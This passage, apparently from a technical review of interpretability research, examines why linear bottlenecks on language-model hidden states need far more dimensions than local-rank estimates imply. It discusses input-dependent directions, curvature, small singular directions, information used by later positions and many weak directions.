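On a flat surface, doubling the distance gives four times as many pairs, so D is 2. For 60 long articles from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, well-trained models gave an average D of about 6.5, so doubling the distance gave about 90 times as many pairs. D was about 5 for program code, more than 10 for randomly shuffled text, and about 2 or less for simple repetition.

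When Du and Tanaka-Ishii let the model see more earlier tokens, the average rose from about 3 to about 8 at 32 tokens, then fell to about 6.5 with longer contexts. As the larger Pythia models trained, the average fell, rose and then slowly fell again. In the study described earlier, Li, Agrawal and colleagues found the same three phases in the effective rank of final-layer states.

The estimate does not show that seven numbers are enough to reproduce a model's predictions. For an article of 20,000 tokens, it uses only about the closest 10,000 of 200 million pairs of positions. It therefore measures how quickly pairs with almost the same predictions become more common as the distance threshold increases. The distance also gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so a change in the log-probability of an absurd continuation counts as much as the same change for a likely one. The change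 to the absurd continuation would barely affect KL divergence.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii also concatenated the vectors of three or five successive positions and found almost the same dimension at small distances. They conclude that the next-token probabilities already contain information about the longer continuation. That may be true of ordinary text, but an unchanged dimension does not show that one prediction determines the following ones. The concatenated vectors also cover only the article's own continuation, whereas the extended logit matrix compares many continuations of the same prompt.

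### One next token or every continuation

A task from the theory of Golowich and colleagues shows the difference. A text consists of n random bits followed by an exact copy of them. Throughout the first half, the next token is random, so predicting it requires no information about the earlier bits. At the halfway point, one number is enough to predict the next token, but predicting the whole copy requires all n bits. Golowich and colleagues show that n + 1 numbers are enough if the logits must depend on them linearly.

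A prediction can depend on many earlier tokens without requiring many dimensions. Suppose the last token of a text usually indicates whether a certain subset of the preceding random bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The model only has to track whether the number of ones so far in that subset is odd or even. The extended logit matrix has rank two, however long the text is.

In the copying task, a transformer can leave each bit at its own position and retrieve it through attention when needed, so no single hidden state has to hold all n bits. But the hidden state at position 10 must pass on the tenth bit even though the prediction there does not depend on it, which is an extreme case of pre-caching. A middle-layer bottleneck that preserved only each position's own next-token prediction could delete the bit at every position without affecting predictions in the first half of the text,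 but the model would then fail to produce the copy.

### Why output rank does not locate a subspace

If the extended logit matrix has exact rank r, each prompt can be described by r numbers that determine everything the model will predict after it. Golowich and colleagues prove that a simple model can then produce the same text from a state x of r numbers. It computes the logits as Bx and, after each new token, multiplies x by a matrix that depends on that token and its position. This simple model can still be large, since with r = 500 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the matrices for a single position would have 25 billion entries.

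The theorem guarantees that these r numbers exist, but no single hidden state has to contain them. They summarise the whole prompt, and a transformer spreads information about the prompt across the keys and values of every token in every layer. The numbers may also be complicated nonlinear functions of the hidden states.

The rank of an imitation can exceed the number of entries in the original model's hidden state. In their 2025 follow-up, Golowich and colleagues used a simplified version of their algorithm to learn a rank-4,000 imitation of TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. The imitation produced readable, slightly odd sentences, such as one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". The original's hidden state must have far fewer than 4,000 entries, because the attention matrices of a single layer that wide would have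 about 64 million parameters.

The relations among prompts also seem to depend more on the text than on the particular network. Golowich and colleagues compared the low-rank approximations of different trained models on the same histories and futures, and found that the relations overlapped far more than chance would predict, even between transformers and Mamba, which has no attention layers. These models have different hidden states, so the overlap cannot come from a shared subspace in one of their layers.

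A narrow layer also does not guarantee a low output rank, because the later layers are nonlinear. One could test how the two are related by measuring how well a linear map predicts the leading row coordinates of the extended logit matrix from each layer's hidden states. Golowich and colleagues studied only outputs, so their results do not show whether any layer encodes these coordinates in a form that a linear bottleneck could preserve.

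## Why the required width exceeds the local rank

A middle-layer state of Llama 3 8B has an estimated local rank of 5.6, but tailcalled needed 1,886 directions to restore a short text's original probability. Flaws in that experiment probably explain part of the gap. Six other causes could also contribute, and several may act at once. Evidence from trained models shows fairly directly that the relevant directions change with the input, that common ways of choosing directions discard some that matter, and that derivatives poorly predict the effects of large changes. Curved coordinates, information used by later positions, and the sum of many weak effects are also plausible causes, but how much of the gap they explain is unknown.

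### Directions that change with the input

A simple function shows how large the gap can get. Suppose h has 1,000 entries, each an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and the output is the squared length of h:

f(h) = |h|² = h₁² + h₂² + … + h₁₀₀₀².

The gradient is 2h, which points straight away from the origin. Since the output is a single number, the local rank is 1 everywhere except at the origin, where the gradient is zero. But each state has its own gradient direction. Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose and averaging over all states gives

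average of (2h)(2h)ᵀ = 4I,

where I is the identity matrix. All 1,000 eigenvalues are equal, so the pooled rank is 1,000 and no direction is a better choice than any other.

A projection onto 100 dimensions keeps 100 of the 1,000 squares, or a tenth of the value on average. Letting the readout add back the average loss of 900 hardly helps.

| Dimensions kept | Average value kept | Typical error after adding back the average loss |
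|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 42.4 |
| 500 | 500 | 31.6 |
| 900 | 900 | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

With 100 dimensions, the bottleneck is barely better than guessing 1,000 for every state.

Engineers use the averaged matrix in a method called active subspaces, which keeps its leading eigenvectors and drops the rest. *Basic Ideas and Tools for Projection-Based Model Reduction* (2019) gives radially symmetric functions, like this one, as an example where no eigenvectors can be dropped. The matrix Σ that Sarkar and Deka wanted to estimate for Gemma is the same matrix, with a Jacobian in place of the gradient.

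If language models behave like this, the pooled rank should be much higher than the local rank, and different texts should need different subspaces. The pooled estimates and tailcalled's subspace overlaps suggest this is true, but both have serious weaknesses. Newer evidence comes from work on Anthropic's Jacobian lens. The lens averages the derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to a middle-layer state over many texts and positions, then applies the unembedding.

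In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the "context coherence" of a push along a given direction, which is the length of the average response divided by the average length of the responses. It equals 1 if the push has the same effect in every context and 0 if the effects cancel out. For |h|² it is 0 in every direction, because the gradients average to zero. In four open language models, coherence was highest for the lens's leading directions and fell steadily down the ranking. A few directions therefore have fairly consistent effects, while the effects of the others depend more on the context. They also show that the singular values of an averaged Jacobian can be quite different from those of any single Jacobian. This is another reason not to treat Fernando and Guitchounts' 6.7, which comes from averaged Jacobians, as a count for individual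 states.

Context coherence can be low even if the important directions stay the same, since a direction could matter for every input but favour a different token each time. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) looked only at directions along which real hidden states move. They found the directions that separate similar tokens in the embedding, then used derivatives to carry them forward to a later layer. There, these directions approximately span the tangent space, the flat space that touches the surface of possible states at one point. They then restricted each Jacobian to this space.

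In Qwen2.5 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, the restricted Jacobians at single inputs were about as large as their number of dimensions would suggest. In the middle and late layers, however, their average over inputs shrank relative to the average of the full Jacobians. The sensitivity is present at each state but largely cancels when averaged over states, as it does for |h|². The drop probably overstates how much the response changes, because the tangent spaces also differ between inputs, which would cause some cancellation even if the later layers responded identically everywhere.

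The variety of the texts matters as well. In a post about the study *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, its author Guda describes changing the content of the prompts while keeping their number fixed. Rewording questions or adding clutter barely changed how many dimensions the states occupied, but including more distinct questions raised the number substantially. These results concern where the states lie, not which directions affect the prediction, but they suggest that a bottleneck fitted to a narrow set of prompts will seem to need fewer dimensions than one that has to handle ordinary text.

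### Curved coordinates

In the |h|² example, the single number |h|² determines the output everywhere, but it is not a linear function of h. Curvature and changing directions are closely related. If a few linear coordinates of h determined the output throughout a region, every gradient there would lie in the span of those coordinates, so the pooled rank could not exceed their number. Curvature deserves separate treatment because it suggests replacing the linear bottleneck with a nonlinear one as a remedy.

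*Active Manifolds* (2019) describes such a remedy for functions with a single output. The method traces a curve along the gradient and records the function's values on it. These values determine the function on every connected level set that the curve crosses. The level sets of |h|² are spheres, and a ray from the origin crosses all of them, so a one-dimensional table replaces 1,000 variables. *Nonlinear Level Set Learning for Function Approximation on Sparse Data* (2021) points out that a linear projection approximates a function well only if the function is nearly constant along the discarded directions.

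One could test this cause in a language model by training a linear and a nonlinear autoencoder on the same layer and texts at a range of widths, then running the rest of the model on each reconstruction and measuring the KL divergence on new text. If the linear autoencoder needed 1,500 numbers and the nonlinear one 50, then curvature, or a choice of directions that depends on the input, would explain most of the gap. If both needed about 1,500, there may be no short list of coordinates that works across many texts, or training may have failed to find one.

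Reconstruction error would be the wrong measure for this comparison, because a method can recover more of the structure in the data and still have a higher error. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) analysed artificial data with two hidden factors. The first appears in the covariance, while the second is uncorrelated with the first and appears only in higher-order statistics. They prove that principal components and linear autoencoders miss the second factor, while a very simple nonlinear autoencoder recovers both. The nonlinear autoencoder nevertheless has the higher reconstruction error.

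*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes a related attempt to release GPT-2 Small's hidden states in a form that protects privacy but remains reasonably useful. One of its theorems predicts that a compressed version of the state, called a local quotient, could achieve this. However, none of the 44 configurations tested with a learned encoder and decoder did. The paper suggests that success would take a larger network and more training. The failure could mean either that suitable coordinates don't exist or that they are hard to learn.

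Mackey and colleagues give an example of curvature in a small network with a 16-dimensional residual stream, which they trained to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a list of eight other numbers. For the addition, the network placed each number on two circles. Together the circles span four linear dimensions, although a single coordinate, the number's position in the cycle of 53, determines the point on both.

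A vector from the origin to a point on a circle centred there is perpendicular to the circle's tangent at that point, whereas a state that is a sum of freely scaled vectors lies inside its own tangent space. Projecting each state onto its tangent space should therefore remove the curved part and keep the linear part. In the small network, this projection reduced performance on addition to chance but barely affected performance on the copying task. Keeping only the perpendicular part had the opposite effect.

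Mackey and colleagues applied the same split to the three language models and read the results with a Jacobian lens on six sets of test prompts. In Qwen, the tangent part alone gave better readings than the whole state on five sets and equally good ones on the sixth. In the other two models, the exceptions involved arithmetic, where OLMo's readings improved with the perpendicular part alone and Llama's got worse with either part alone. Curved coordinates therefore seem to matter for some tasks, but most of what this lens can find is linear. The lens is itself a linear map, so it could easily miss information in a curved form. Curvature is a plausible cause, but no one has yet shown that its effect is large.

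### Small directions that matter

Most bottleneck experiments keep the directions with the most variance or the largest singular values. If the required width exceeds the local rank because of this choice, a different set of the same number of directions should preserve the predictions better.

Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. They also note that, in Anthropic's original study, the combinations of token directions found by the lens never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance. In practice, though, variance is still a somewhat useful guide. Ostrow and colleagues found that pushes along principal components had much larger effects than pushes along random directions. In Qwen3 14B, their effects matched those of the lens's own directions after the first five.

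The most detailed evidence against choosing directions by size is in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. The study compares two measures of a change in the logits, using δ(a) for the change in token a's logit and V for the size of the vocabulary:

logit distance = (1/V) Σ (δ(a) − δ(b))²

prediction change ≈ ½ Σ p(a) p(b) (δ(a) − δ(b))²

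Both sums run over all pairs of tokens. The first counts every pair equally, and nearly all pairs consist of implausible tokens. The second approximates the KL divergence and gives almost all its weight to pairs in which both tokens are likely. For example, if "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half, raising one logit by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 produces a logit distance of 0.08 and a prediction change of 0.02 nats. The same change to the logits of two very unlikely tokens produces the same logit distance but almost no prediction change.

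The study covered seven Pythia models, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. It sorted the singular directions of each unembedding matrix into 20 equal-sized bands. At the 128th token of each of 1,024 web documents, it replaced the final hidden state's component in one band with the average from other documents. For comparison, it made changes of the same length in random subspaces.

In all ten models, changing the band with the smallest singular values moved the logits less than the random changes did, but altered the predictions several times as much. The study's "consequence spectrum" is each band's ratio of prediction change to logit distance, divided by the same ratio for random changes. It stayed within about a factor of two of the value for random changes in most bands and rose steeply only in the last few. This is probably because the unembedding vectors of the two most likely tokens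 differ unusually strongly along the directions in those last bands, while the vocabulary as a whole hardly varies along them.

The damage varies across documents. In 47 to 68 percent of them, changing the bottom band altered the prediction more than a random change did, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. A bottleneck without these directions could therefore preserve many predictions but badly damage a minority.

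This extends a result from *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), where Cancedda found that deleting the same band from the state after the last layers raised the loss more than deleting equally many random directions. The comparison at equal length rules out the simplest explanation, which is that the random directions held a smaller part of the state. Cancedda also found that removing the band at intermediate layers raises the loss by interfering with attention sinks, positions that attract a large share of attention whatever their content. The smallest directions can therefore matter in the middle of the model for reasons unrelated to the choice between two leading tokens.

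The consequence-spectrum study also tested other ways to choose which directions to remove, cutting 5, 10 or 20 percent of the unembedding's rank. Removing the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than removing random ones in every model, but removing the singular directions with the smallest expected effect on the prediction raised it less than removing random ones in all ten models at 10 and 20 percent.

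A third method, which also accounts for how much the states vary along each direction, did better still in most models. So the result is evidence against ranking by the unembedding's singular values, but not against every use of variance. It covers only the final hidden state. For middle layers, the best evidence is still Salfati's finding that the leading principal components of one block in Mistral 7B hardly overlapped with the directions that best predicted the last block's output.

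*Swift-SVD* (2026) compared the effective rank of whole layers' outputs with a standard measure of how much each layer contributes to the model's performance, and found that important layers tended to have lower effective ranks. A bottleneck may therefore do the most damage at layers whose outputs fit into few dimensions, even though those layers may look like good places for one.

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, choosing for each token the layer whose state had the strongest first-order effect on the next-token prediction. At each chosen state, they computed the gradient of the log-probability of the token that actually came next, which defines a one-dimensional prediction subspace. They then split the autoencoder's reconstruction error into parts along and perpendicular to the gradient, and added each part back separately.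 The loss for the original state can be calculated from a separate figure in the paper.

| State passed to the later layers | Next-token loss |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 3.778 |
| Reconstruction plus the error along the gradient | 3.667 |
| Reconstruction plus the rest of the error | 4.108 |
| Original state | about 3.98 |

Restoring the part along the gradient lowered the loss by 0.111, while restoring the rest raised it by 0.330. The average absolute cosine between the original state and the gradient was 0.033, so the gradient direction accounts for roughly a thousandth of the state's squared length. Losing that direction adds little squared error, so a method that minimises squared error may not preserve it.

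Zeng and colleagues' autoencoder lowers the loss but reproduces the original model's predictions less faithfully than an ordinary autoencoder at a fixed layer. Its KL divergence from the original model was 495 on the paper's scale (probably a total over 512 tokens), compared with 109 for the ordinary autoencoder. When they retrained the decoder to match the original model's distributions, the divergence fell to 98, and the loss rose to 0.07 above the original's. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder improves prediction by removing irrelevant components of the state, but these results show that those components matter for reproducing the model's own predictions, including its mistakes.

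### Changes too large for a derivative

A derivative is a reliable guide only to small changes in the state, and a narrow projection makes a large one. In the |h|² example, keeping 100 of 1,000 dimensions removes a component about 30 units long from a state about 32 units long. Extrapolating from the derivative gives a fall in the output of 1,800, from 1,000 to −800, but a squared length can't be negative, and the output actually falls by 900.

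The table from ScopeSAE shows a similar discrepancy. Adding the gradient part of the error back to the reconstruction gives the original state minus the perpendicular part. To first order, removing the perpendicular part has no effect on the log-probability of the next token, yet it lowered the loss by about 0.31. Some of this may come from other positions, since the experiment apparently altered every token's state, while each gradient covers only a state's effect on its own prediction. The rest must come from the size of the change. Together with Sarkar and Deka's finding that derivatives barely predicted the effect of setting features to zero or to their average, this is fairly direct evidence that local sensitivity is a poor guide to the effect of removing part of the state.

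One could measure how much this cause contributes by removing the discarded component gradually. If a derivative-based analysis is adequate, removing half of the component should produce about a quarter of the KL divergence produced by removing all of it. A much smaller share would mean the divergence grows faster than expected from the derivatives at the original state.

Later layers could amplify the error. Fernando and Guitchounts attribute the steep fall of effective rank in early layers to those layers amplifying a few directions and suppressing the rest. Their evidence is a weak correlation across layers (−0.33, p = 0.06). An error along one of the amplified directions would grow on its way to the output. Tailcalled's experiment gives a more direct sign of amplification, since layer outputs grew far beyond their usual size at intermediate widths.

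Later layers can repair errors as well as amplify them. The stratification study randomly rotated the state's component in a small subspace at about an eighth of the model's depth, turning it more than 90 degrees from its original direction. By the second-to-last layer, the component was back to within 2 degrees in all seven dense models. In the three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks, the remaining angle was between about 2 and 5 degrees. It was larger on more varied prompts, reaching about 30 degrees in the largest model. This experiment disturbed only a few directions once, leaving the others available to correct them, whereas Tailcalled's projection removed the same directions at every layer, leaving much less information for repairing errors.

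### What later positions need

The local ranks for Llama 3 8B describe a state's effect on one next-token prediction. Thomas, Salfati and tailcalled reduced the dimension of the states or layer outputs at every position, so their bottlenecks also had to preserve the information that later predictions use from each state through attention.

Let J₀ be the Jacobian from a state to its own prediction, and let J₁, J₂, … be the Jacobians from that state to the predictions one, two and more positions later. The rank of the matrix formed by stacking them is the number of independent directions that affect at least one of the predictions. This rank is at least the rank of J₀ and at most the sum of all the ranks, or d if that is smaller. If the state's own prediction and 300 later ones each depended on six directions that no other prediction depended on, the total would be 1,806. Real predictions must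 share many directions, so this example only illustrates how a small number of directions for one prediction could be compatible with a large number for a whole text.

Ostrow and colleagues measured lag coherence, which is 1 if a push to the state has the same effect at every later position in the window, and lower if the effect changes from one position to the next. In all four models, lag coherence was highest for the Jacobian lens's leading directions and fell steadily down the ranking. This fits the idea that later positions need additional directions, but it could also mean that the same direction has different effects at different distances.

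*MicroLens* provides the clearest evidence so far that a hidden state supplies information for later predictions. It shows that Gemma 3 4B stores a city's state or country at the city's token and uses it later. This finding demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how many directions it takes up.

Evidence from the stratification study appears more general. The study rotated two small sets of directions at every generation step in ten instruction-tuned models. Rotating the set with more variance changed the first generated token in 64 percent of outputs, and the first change came at position 1.17 on average, counting from zero. For the other set, the figures were 28 percent and 5.63. The study interprets this as a sign that some directions affect the immediate output and others affect later text.

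A weaker disturbance would also take longer to change the top token. If a disturbance has the same chance q of changing it at each step, the average number of unchanged tokens before the first change is (1 − q)/q, which is 0.6 for q = 0.64 and 2.6 for q = 0.28. Both measured averages are about twice these values, probably because some prompts are easier to disturb than others, but their ratio is almost what the formula predicts. The delay is therefore not evidence that the second set is reserved for later tokens.

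The mechanism behind this cause is known, but no one has measured how much width it adds. An experiment could do so by applying the same bottleneck first at only the last position and then at every position. The difference in width at equal agreement would be the extra width that later tokens require.

### Many weak directions

Soft counts such as the effective rank give little weight to weak directions, but a bottleneck removes all of them at once. The theory of active subspaces makes this precise. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the eigenvalues of the averaged gradient matrix, *A Riemannian View on Active Subspaces* (2026) gives the approximation error from keeping k directions as

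c · √(λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + … + λ_d),

where the constant c depends on how the inputs are distributed. For |h|² with 100 directions kept, the sum is 3,600 and c is 1, which gives 60. This is an upper bound on the typical error, which was 42.4.

The error bound is proportional to the square root of the discarded sensitivity, so discarding only 1 percent of the total sensitivity still leaves a tenth of the maximum bound, which is the bound when every direction is discarded. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 6 of 4,096 eigenvalues equal 1 and the other 4,090 equal 0.0001. The participation ratio is 6.8, so most researchers would call this matrix roughly seven-dimensional. Keeping only the six strong directions leaves 25 percent of the maximum bound, because the weak directions still add up. Reducing the bound to 20 percent requires keeping about 1,530 directions, and reducing it to 10 percent requires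 about 3,450.

Weak directions alone could thus account for a gap of several hundredfold, even if the function were linear and every input used the same directions. Whether they do depends on the tail of the real spectrum, which most studies leave out. One could add up the tail from the full spectra that Wang and colleagues have for GPT-2 Small.

Existing experiments support this only indirectly. The stratification study compared two disturbances at an early layer. One halved the state's component in thousands of weakly aligned directions, and the other completely randomised the component in about four directions close to the prediction. The resulting KL divergences were nearly the same, at 0.047 and 0.052 nats. In the study's interpretation, many small effects added up to one large one.

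Both figures are hard to interpret, however. The thousands of directions probably contain most of the state's length, so halving the component along them is close to shrinking the whole state, and the normalisation in later layers largely cancels such a change. Later layers also repair the kind of disturbance made in the four directions. Randomly rearranging the large component, which kept its length but destroyed its direction, produced about 2.8 nats. This shows that the component matters, but the rearrangement also moves the state nearly three times as far as halving does.

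Steering experiments show that a threshold can easily hide weak effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different steering vectors have the same effect. In their proof, they add to a steering vector any direction that the Jacobian from the state to the logits maps to zero. The proof holds only to first order and requires the Jacobian's rank to be below d.

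To test the idea, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They then scored the generated text for traits such as politeness. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. But with 100 test prompts and independent scores, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.11. The test therefore can't distinguish a direction with no effect from one with a weak effect, and it doesn't show the effect of removing thousands of such directions together.

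### A small interface or poorly chosen directions

The stratification study proposes that the small and large dimension estimates are both correct because they describe different things. In its account, the model produces the next token through a narrow prediction interface, while the rest of the state carries out computation that measurements of the output mostly miss. On prompts with one-token answers, the two parts of the interface that vary between prompts had participation ratios of about 4 and 10.5. Neither ratio grew with the width of the hidden state, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192 across the models.

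The few directions in the interface cannot be enough to reproduce the model's output. When the study replaced the rest of the state at each generation step with its value from the step before, every output changed by the second token in all ten models tested, even though the interface itself was up to date.

Other parts of the account are weaker. The study describes the complement of the interface as expanding as models grow, but only the number of available dimensions increased with width. The complement's participation ratio stayed between 33 and 65 and did not. The study chose most of the interface's directions by how much states vary along them, which doesn't guarantee that those directions determine the prediction. Guda's post describes the boundaries as cuts through a continuum and calls the proposed reason for the interface's constant size an open question.

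Alternatively, the practical rank may be high mainly because experimenters have chosen poor subspaces. Similarly, the full-width lens correction for GPT-2 Small in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* kept a numerical rank close to 768 throughout training, although a rank-64 correction can do almost as well at the final layer. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* supports the same view for compression. It used the sensitivity of the final loss to divide a fixed rank budget among layers, and reports that this helped preserve the directions relevant to the prediction.

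The experiments on the complement don't rule this explanation out. The complement contains everything outside a few dozen directions chosen mostly by variance, so it could include a modest number of crucial directions. Disturbing all of it would then badly damage the predictions even if most of its dimensions were unimportant.

But no one has shown that choosing better directions can close a gap of several hundredfold. The improved rankings in the consequence-spectrum study reduced the rank by at most a fifth, and a lens doesn't have to supply the later layers with usable states. The missing experiment is to train the directions of a linear bottleneck directly on the KL divergence, with the rest of the model frozen, and test it at every position of new text. Poor selection would explain most of the gap if a few dozen trained directions were enough, but if the model still needed hundreds or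 thousands, the width would reflect how it uses its hidden states.
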